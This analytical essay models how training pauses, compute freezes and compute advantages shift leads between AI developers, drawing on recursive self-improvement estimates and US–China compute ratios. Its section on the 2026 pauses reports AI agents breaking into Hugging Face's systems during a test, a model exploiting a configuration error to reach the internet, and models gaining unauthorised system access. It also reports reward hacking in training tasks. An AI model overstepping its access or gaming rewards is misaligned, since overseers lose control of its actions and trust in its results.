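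Investors may be less patient than suppliers. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, noted that OpenAI's August pause came as shareholders were complaining about its growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion. Yet by November, after a second pause, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Pauses of a few weeks evidently didn't drive investors away, but that is weak evidence about how they would react to a six-month pause.

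A pause could make a company lose staff or help it keep them. Researchers who want to build the most capable models may leave a company that has stopped building them. But in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI development. A company that refused to slow down might lose some of them.

### Freezing compute while methods improve

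Some measures, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a ban on new data centres, would stop the growth of compute without restricting research. Progress would then come only from better methods.

Suppose compute grows by a factor of c each year and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a. Effective compute, which counts both, then grows by a factor of ca each year. A capability that people expect in T years needs effective compute to grow by (ca)^T. If compute is frozen, better methods alone must provide this growth, which takes T(1 + ln c/ln a) years. The freeze therefore delays the capability by T × ln c/ln a years, in proportion to the original forecast.

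Suppose compute triples each year and methods improve sixfold, so that ln c/ln a is about 0.61. The same freeze then delays a capability one year away by about seven months, and one ten years away by about six years. If methods improved only threefold a year, the delay would equal the original forecast, so a capability five years away would take ten. Two people who agree about the policy and the growth rates can therefore disagree about how long a delay the freeze would cause, because one of them expects powerful AI sooner.

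For each month of a compute freeze, the frozen side falls another 0.38 months behind a rival whose compute isn't frozen. After five years the lag is 1.9 years. At its slower pace, the frozen side would need another 3.1 years to reach the level the rival had at the five-year mark. Gan distinguishes this catch-up time from the lag.

A temporary freeze on compute growth sets a developer back by much less than the length of the freeze. If compute stops growing for six months and then resumes growing from the frozen level, the developer ends up 2.3 months behind, because better methods still provide most of the usual progress during the freeze. If the developer can buy enough compute to return to the earlier trend when the freeze ends, it loses nothing in the long run. These figures depend on methods improving at the old pace without extra chips, which is doubtful because researchers need compute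 to test their ideas.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then restricted the use of its most capable models inside its research clusters. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but it was still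 holding back some smaller experiments in September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The second pause was shorter and broader. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

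Anthropic also had incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In response, it paused the riskier tasks in its reinforcement learning for several weeks, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Most of these tasks had resumed by the end of August. Some of its earlier interruptions may have slowed its progress more. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. From early April it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped most work on new features. Most teams had returned to their usual work by early summer.

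The April freeze shows how a pause can delay progress by less than its length. Anthropic's staff used the month to check and repair the training tasks, and found that more than 10% of them were broken or rewarded cheating. Such repairs make later training more useful, so at least part of the month wasn't lost.

It is hard to tell how much any of this slowed later models. According to 刘, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that new models would still arrive soon but that the pause would affect later releases. The launch of GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the pause is therefore not evidence that the pause left progress unaffected. The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* makes the same point about Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, which the post's author believes finished training well before its release.

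OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, apparently because of safety concerns rather than lost training time. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at its tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 outperforms Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, but nobody outside the company knows how good it would have been without the pauses. Outsiders also can't easily check OpenAI's motive for pausing, and 刘 cites online commenters who suspected that a safety pause could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly.

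OpenAI also did not fix the length of its pause in advance. Its return to training in the autumn depended on its confidence in new safeguards, not on a date. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If safety work becomes harder as models become more capable, pauses of this kind would get longer.

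The safeguards still in place may slow OpenAI more than its pauses did. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if all of OpenAI's research had stopped on those days, under the accumulated-effort formula with yearly tripling it would be only about eight days behind a year later. But OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the model use it monitors. If this applied to all of its research, the same chips would do only 83% as much work, and the lag would grow towards two months and then level off. The true lag is probably much smaller, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all of its computing this way and Anthropic has also added monitoring.

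## Returns to research, and whether AI progress speeds itself up

For two developers on the same path, the ratio of their capabilities keeps widening only if the leader's percentage growth rate keeps rising. AI could keep raising that rate by itself, because better systems speed up the research that produces the next ones. But research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Economists have a model for comparing the two effects.

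### The Jones model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach a given capability. Let R be research input, meaning researchers, the chips they experiment on and any AI systems that help them. In suitable units, A improves at the rate

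dA/dt = A^φ R^λ

The exponent λ describes how the pace of improvement changes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the pace. If λ is ½, doubling the input raises the pace by only 41%, which can happen when researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, a constant research input raises A by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage falls as A rises, so steady growth needs more and more research. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find. If φ is above 1, past discoveries help so much that a constant input raises A by a larger percentage each year.

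Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling A lets those chips do twice as much research. R is then proportional to A, so dA/dt = kA^(φ + λ) for some constant k. The percentage growth rate rises with A if φ + λ is above 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same as the condition

r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

Ord's equation has the same form, but the exponent he calls r corresponds to φ + λ here.

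If λ is 1, r is the number of times A doubles when accumulated research effort doubles. If r is 2, each doubling of A takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before, but the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the work takes only 71% as long. If r is ½, each doubling takes four times as much work, which takes twice as long even with the doubled workforce.

### What a pause does to the ratio

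When research input comes from outside the developer and keeps growing, a paused developer's lag shrinks after it resumes, because it is missing only a fixed amount of accumulated effort. The ratio may behave differently. With λ at 1 and φ at any value except 1, the Jones equation gives

A^(1 − φ) = (1 − φ)E + constant

where E is accumulated effort. The two developers' values of A^(1 − φ) therefore differ by a fixed amount after the pause. If φ is below 1, both values grow without limit, the difference becomes negligible, and the ratio returns to 1. If φ is exactly 1, the equation gives ln A = E + constant instead, so the log gap stays fixed. If φ is above 1, A^(1 − φ) shrinks towards zero as A grows. The leader approaches zero while the follower is still a fixed distance away, so the ratio grows without limit.

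The table shows what happens after a six-month pause if research input triples every year. The units are chosen so that every case starts with a ratio of 3.

| | On resuming | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, φ = ½ | 3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.35 |
| Ratio, φ = 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ratio, φ = 2 | 3 | 4.7 | 42 | none: A has reached infinity |
| Lag in months | 6 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 1.7 where φ is ½ or 1 |

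The lag is the same in each case because it depends only on accumulated effort. When φ is 2, the follower's lag shrinks over time, but the ratio between the two developers rises from 3 to 42. This happens because both are speeding up so sharply that even a shorter lag contains far more progress.

A value of φ above 1 would be unusual. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that it is also below 1 in studies of software and AI algorithms, before counting any help from AI. So as long as people and purchased chips do the research, a one-time loss should fade from both the ratio and the lag.

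If AI does the research, the ratio can widen with a much lower φ. When λ is 1, any φ above zero makes r greater than 1. The lag also stops shrinking, because the paused developer's AI researchers did not improve during the pause. Developers today are somewhere between these two cases, and how much a delay matters depends on the size of r and how much of the research AI does.

### Eth and Davidson's estimates

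Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems that do AI research make progress accelerate without further human effort. Eth and Davidson call it a software intelligence explosion if better software alone can drive it.

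They illustrate the condition with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

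Suppose a competitor starts two months after the leader, when the leader is twice as efficient as the competitor. In the slowing case, the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the competitor's falls to about 1.14 by the end of the leader's second year. In the accelerating case, it reaches about 14 by the end of the leader's seventh month.

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Their most relevant evidence is an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition from 2012 to 2022, when the efficiency of the algorithms doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published on computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and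 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Counting techniques applied after the main training might double r, and so might counting new abilities that efficiency measures miss. These adjustments bring their estimate to between 1 and 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so the method may attribute to research some progress that came from additional chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of hardware.

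That range includes both outcomes, and the adjustments behind it are larger than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold of 1. The image recognition data also measure the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody prevents it, but that no one can be confident either way.

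Progress could be fast for a while even with r below 1, because automation would add so many researchers at once. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, and software would improve about 30-fold within a year. A competitor that automated its research six months after the leader would be behind by a factor of about 14 when it did so, and by a factor of about 2.2 a year after that. A delay just before automation could therefore produce a very large lead without any lasting acceleration.

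### Whether current feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is today, when AI does only part of the research. They express each link in the loop as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × (elasticity of research effort to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

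Eth and Davidson's condition is the special case where the two elasticities multiply to 1, so doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the research AI can do.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With these values, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

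No one has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

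This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean about 4% per point. But the 9% is an average over more than a year. If productivity had risen from two to four times its old level over just the last four points, the recent figure would be 17% per point, above the threshold.

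The value of r matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so a 9% effect would be enough. But research effort may have more than tripled. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth as research effort would lower r and raise the threshold again.

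### How quickly a lead can compound

These conditions determine whether a lead can compound but not how quickly. An improvement speeds up later research only after a developer has tested it, trained it into a new model and started using that model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this wait in a model of the feedback loop.

Burtsev defines a reproduction number, N = χa/σ, where a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Capability is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a small difference between two developers is a gap in log capability. If each developer's progress depends only on its own feedback, the gap grows when N is above 1 and shrinks when N is below 1. In the Jones model, if AI does all the research and χ is 1, then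 a is λ and σ is 1 − φ, so N equals r.

The time between an improvement and its effect on research, the feedback time d, limits how fast the gap can grow. Each cycle of this length multiplies a small log gap by at most N, so the gap's growth rate cannot exceed ln N/d. With N at 2 and a six-month cycle, a 10% lead could grow to at most about 46% in a year. More chips or staff could bring the developer closer to this limit, but exceeding it would require a shorter cycle or stronger feedback.

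Burtsev also expects N to fall as developers exhaust a given approach to AI. Strong acceleration could then last for a while but stop until someone finds a new approach. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, the time from human-level to far more capable AI shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. Burtsev chose the values in these scenarios to illustrate the model, since no one has measured the main quantities.

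In a version of the model with several laboratories, improvements spread between them, and AI progress can accelerate across the industry even if no laboratory could sustain it alone. This acceleration is not enough to show that delays compound, because the leader's advantage may still shrink. Suppose two identical laboratories each have an N of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.5 from the other's. The sum is 1.2, so progress accelerates, but the gap between them depends on the difference, 0.2, so it shrinks.

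### Harder ideas, scarce chips and human work

The models already include a common objection to an intelligence explosion, that ideas get harder to find, because φ below 1 means that each percentage gain takes more research than the last. With λ at 1 and φ at ½, research gets steadily harder, but r is still 2. The objection holds only if difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce. That must happen eventually, because a fixed set of chips has some limit to what it can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit is just above human ability.

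Chips are a more immediate constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. One study tried to measure how well research labour can replace experimental compute, with inconclusive results.

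Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also catch errors before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear. Small experiments can be informative too. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

Small experiments are less useful if the best methods work only at large scale. A study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that methods for the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Better algorithms would then stop helping once efficiency caught up with compute, and developers would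 need more chips to go further. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building larger models every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the scale those chips allow.

The months needed to train a model also limit the feedback. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to make each training run shorter than the last. If the first run took two months and each later one took three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If training has a minimum length, as Ord's generation time implies, the runs can't keep getting shorter, but any shortening before they reach that minimum would still raise Burtsev's speed limit.

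Some research may also still need people. If people have to do a fifth of the work and already spend all their time on it, research can go at most five times as fast, however capable the AI is. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involve launching them and 25% of those that involve writing code for running models. Reducing the human share from a fifth to a tenth would double the maximum speed, so the remaining tasks would become more valuable to automate.

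Uneven automation could also cause a burst of progress that stalls. If two parts of training each account for half the cost and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. The developer that entered such a burst first would gain a lead, but the lead would shrink once its competitor had made the same improvements.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Developers report large gains in research work. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In answer to separate questions, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff to keep their coding agents for three months. These figures show that researchers value the tools, but more code does not necessarily mean proportionally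 better models.

Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that research work must speed up far more than overall progress does, because AI assistance does not directly give a developer more chips or data. If compute triples and methods improve sixfold each year, doubling the overall pace without faster growth in compute would require methods to improve about 2.6 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. With λ at ½, this would take almost seven times the research input. A company whose staff were really four times as productive might therefore not have doubled its overall pace.

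*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up its own progress is met when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Despite its staff's reports, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached that point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement). It invited METR to examine the claim and gave it 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff.

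METR reached a different conclusion in its November report, which drew partly on index scores and estimated a speed-up of about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3. That same week, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks the company had already crossed it.

METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to 80,000 Hours, METR also judged that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted.

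Anthropic's redactions make the 80% figure harder to check than the speed-up itself. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to seek a stock market valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors might welcome evidence that Anthropic's AI improves itself, but crossing the threshold also commits the company to stronger security and monitoring.

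Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubled pace does not show that r is above 1 or that progress will keep accelerating. The doubling could be a one-time change like the one in April 2024, in which case it would widen the gap in index points only for a while. The gap will keep growing only if the pace rises again, and AI is the cause only if that rise comes from more than added chips or staff. Cotra warns that, on a simple extrapolation, superintelligence could arrive within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

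METR found some support for that possibility. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the essential stages of training entirely on its own, according to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. People still do part of the work, and how much they limit the acceleration will depend on how quickly AI takes over that part.

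The capability trend alone may not soon show whether AI progress is speeding itself up. In Burtsev's model, feedback that has just become self-sustaining looks like ordinary progress at first, and extra money or chips can produce rapid growth without it. A more direct test would measure how much each new model raises research productivity compared with the previous one, and how much research effort grew over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the data this requires, including the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, for which they found no public figures.

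## How much time an advantage in computing power buys

A chip shortage leaves a developer with a fraction of its rival's compute, rather than stopping it for a set number of months. To compare a shortage with a delay, we have to convert that fraction into time. The conversion depends on how much capability extra compute adds and how fast the leader is progressing.

Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal step in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If a developer gains one step by going from 1,000 chips to 10,000, the next step takes 100,000. This is probably because a model learns common patterns first, and the rarer patterns that remain take many more examples and a larger model to learn.

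*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how METR's time horizon responds to training compute when methods stay the same. Its estimate implies that each doubling of compute makes the horizon about 37% longer. The second doubling uses twice as much extra compute as the first for the same percentage gain. On Epoch AI's index, which behaves roughly like the logarithm of the horizon, each doubling adds about the same number of points.

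### From a compute ratio to a lag

Suppose the leader's compute grows exponentially at rate g and the follower always has 1/R as much. If the leader had the follower's present compute τ years ago, its compute has since grown by a factor of R:

e^(gτ) = R, so τ = ln R / g

A leader with sixteen times the follower's compute is four doublings ahead. If the leader's compute triples each year, it doubles every 7.6 months, so the follower has as much compute as the leader had about 30 months ago.

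This is also the lag in capability if the follower, on reaching a given amount of compute, uses the same methods the leader used at that amount. But those methods would be 30 months old by then, and the follower is unlikely to still be using them if newer methods spread. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release.

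If the follower has the leader's current methods, the relevant quantity is effective compute. Let methods improve at rate a. The leader's effective compute grows at rate g + a and is still R times the follower's, so

τ = ln R / (g + a)

If compute triples and methods improve sixfold each year, the follower's lag is about 11.5 months, down from 30 months with compute growth alone. This assumes that both developers get new methods at the same time. If methods reach the follower d years late, the lag in years is (ln R + ad)/(g + a), where R is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, and g and a are the continuous annual growth rates of compute and methods (here ln 3 and ln 6). A six-month delay would raise the lag to about 15 months.

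In all these versions, each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. Going from two to four times the follower's compute adds as much time as going from 16 to 32 times, though it takes far fewer chips.

### The 13-month estimate

According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese ones rent abroad. IFP concludes from the past relationship between compute and capability that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. That is about 3.3 months for each of the four doublings.

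At that rate, effective compute would grow about 13-fold a year. Hardware alone is growing much more slowly, so the estimate makes sense only if Chinese developers can use fairly recent methods. If compute triples each year, methods would have to improve about 4.3-fold a year. Published estimates of the annual improvement in methods include threefold, 3.5-fold and sixfold, which would give leads of about 15, 14 and 11.5 months. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress could move the estimated lead by a couple of months either way. Uncertainty about the number of chips would add to that.

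Epoch AI measures an average lag of only seven months. IFP attributes most of the difference between this and the predicted lead to distillation, which it thinks recovers about half of that lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This fits the logarithmic formula, since a fourfold increase is two, or half, of the four doublings.

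Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) gives a wider range. It equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, or half to one generation of models (a full generation being, for example, GPT-4 to GPT-5). A tenfold advantage is 3.3 doublings, so the range is 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At IFP's rate, the same advantage would equal about 11 months.

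Alexander gives no calculation, but the lower end of his range corresponds to growth of tenfold a year, a plausible rate for hardware and methods together. It therefore implies that the leader and the follower share methods. The upper end corresponds to 3.2-fold a year, which is close to the growth of hardware alone, and implies that the follower's methods are as old as its compute. He also writes that most advances by one country spread quickly to the other, which supports the lower end.

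The two estimates also count different chips, since IFP compares leading laboratories and Alexander compares national totals. The table applies IFP's rate to several published ratios.

| What the ratio compares | US advantage | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese compute, AI Futures Project | 5 times | 7.5 months |
| National totals, Astral Codex Ten | 10 times | 11 months |
| Leading laboratories, IFP via ChinaTalk | 16 times | 13 months |
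| Chip production, low estimate, IFP | 50 times | 18 months |
| Chip production, high estimate, IFP | 100 times | 22 months |

The largest ratio is 20 times the smallest, but the lead it implies is less than three times as long. Chip production is also the wrong basis for estimating the present lead, because Chinese developers buy, smuggle and rent chips made elsewhere. IFP estimates that American developers can use about ten times as much compute as Chinese developers.

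National totals have a different weakness, because no single developer controls all of a country's chips. AI Futures Project expects China to be only three to six months behind despite the fivefold American advantage, and notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses. The division may favour the United States, since Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that individual American technology giants have a greater number of advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined.

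The formula gives 11 months for a rise in the compute advantage from tenfold to 100-fold. IFP's August 2026 policy report allows a rough check. According to the report, tighter controls could raise the American advantage from tenfold to well over 100-fold, adding "several months" to a lead of about eight months. Countering distillation could add another seven, and in the best case the total lead might exceed two years. To reach two years, the extra chips would have to add at least nine months.

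### If compute grows more slowly

So far the leader's growth rate has been fixed. Whitfill and colleagues consider what would happen to the trend in time horizons if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon Y depends on effective compute AC, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Methods improve as in the Jones model, except that E, the compute used for experiments, is the only research input:

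dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) E^λ

The exponent 1 − β is the one called φ earlier, so a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g

Here γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. Halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the horizon, whatever the exact values.

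This result is harsher than the earlier calculation for a compute freeze, in which methods kept improving sixfold a year. If methods depend on experiments, their percentage growth would also decline during a long freeze.

The model assumes that additional researchers, whether people or AI systems, can't make up for missing experiments, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A compute slowdown would matter less if AI labour can replace some experiments and grows much faster than human staff.

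The forecast also requires γ to stay constant. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families. Models within each family use the same training methods but different amounts of compute. The researchers ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. They plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute, which gives a straight line if γ is constant.

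A single slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The points levelled off at the top, which could mean that each doubling of compute was helping less. But Meta had trained its small and large models on the same data, so the large ones may not have used their compute well. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%. The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive.

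Their main forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030. Compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. The time horizon at 50% reliability reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches one month seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth falls in the slow period.

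Progress since November 2025 suggests that the 50% forecast is too late. Whitfill and colleagues started from METR's original seven-month doubling time. If recent models can handle a week of work and the doubling time is now 3.6 months, models will be able to handle a month of work in about seven months. They would then reach the milestone before the projected slowdown began. A slowdown in 2028 would still delay more demanding milestones, such as tasks that take a person several years.

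### Longer projects

Epoch AI argues that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer to plan and build. It estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and deploying it.

| Main task | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
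| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times matter because investors are unsure of the returns. They are likely to fund a thousandfold expansion in stages, seeing what the resulting models earn before deciding whether to continue. Each decision takes longer as the projects grow. When Epoch AI made its estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

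Lead times can also be shortened. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that size usually takes one to two years, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Epoch AI says the true effect could be half as large. The slowdown isn't yet visible across the industry, since the world's AI computing capacity was recently doubling every seven months. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because today's data centres reflect decisions investors made a year or more ago.

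If Epoch AI is right, the effect would reach the leader before the follower. The follower's next project, at a sixteenth of the leader's scale, would have a lead time about 14 months shorter. The follower could then expand faster and reduce the compute ratio, if it could get the chips.

### Whether extra compute is buying less

Even if compute kept growing at its present rate, each doubling could start to add less capability, partly because companies now rely more on reinforcement learning. According to Hindustan Times, American companies have used up most of the text on the internet and now devote more than half of their compute to techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The newspaper describes the technique as less efficient. The change in share gave reinforcement learning a tenfold increase in compute, on top of the growth in total compute. That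 increase can't be repeated, because a share of one half can at most double.

Progress might also be narrower than the scores suggest. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. IFP warns that these gains may not transfer to tasks that are harder to check. Ord expects growth to level off eventually, partly because of a lack of suitable training data.

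The 2026 models show no slowdown yet. Scores on Epoch AI's index have kept rising at about the same rate since September 2024. IFP reports that Anthropic's Mythos models are on a steeper trend in Anthropic's own tests, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR found in November that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which is further evidence against a slowdown, though it concerns only one company.

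None of this measures the returns to compute directly. Better methods, more data and AI research assistance could hide a fall in what each doubling of compute contributes. Isolating the effect of compute requires comparing models that differ in little else, as Whitfill and colleagues did. Their models date from 2024, before reinforcement learning took up half of the compute.

More compute evidently still helps. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips. The report doesn't give the size of the shortage, so we can't use it to estimate how many months a doubling of compute saves.

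### How slower growth changes the lead

If compute and methods both start to grow at half their present rates, every doubling takes twice as long, and the 13-month lead over a follower that still has a sixteenth of the leader's compute eventually becomes 26 months. The leader's advantage in capability doesn't change, because with shared methods the ratio of time horizons is R^γ, which doesn't depend on the growth rates. For a sixteenfold compute advantage, this ratio is about 3.5.

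Each month of the lead is therefore worth half as much on a logarithmic scale. A fall in the returns to compute has a different effect, as the last row of the table shows.

| Sixteenfold compute advantage | Lag | Yearly growth of horizon | Ratio of horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows 13-fold a year | 13 months | 3.2-fold | 3.5 |
| Compute and methods grow at half the rate | 26 months | 1.8-fold | 3.5 |
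| Growth unchanged, γ falls by half | 13 months | 1.8-fold | 1.9 |

In the last two rows, the leader's capability grows equally slowly, but only slower growth in inputs lengthens the lag. If each doubling of compute improves capability less, the leader is still 13 months ahead, but the capability gap is smaller. Whether a compute advantage gives the leader more time when AI progress slows therefore depends on the cause of the slowdown.

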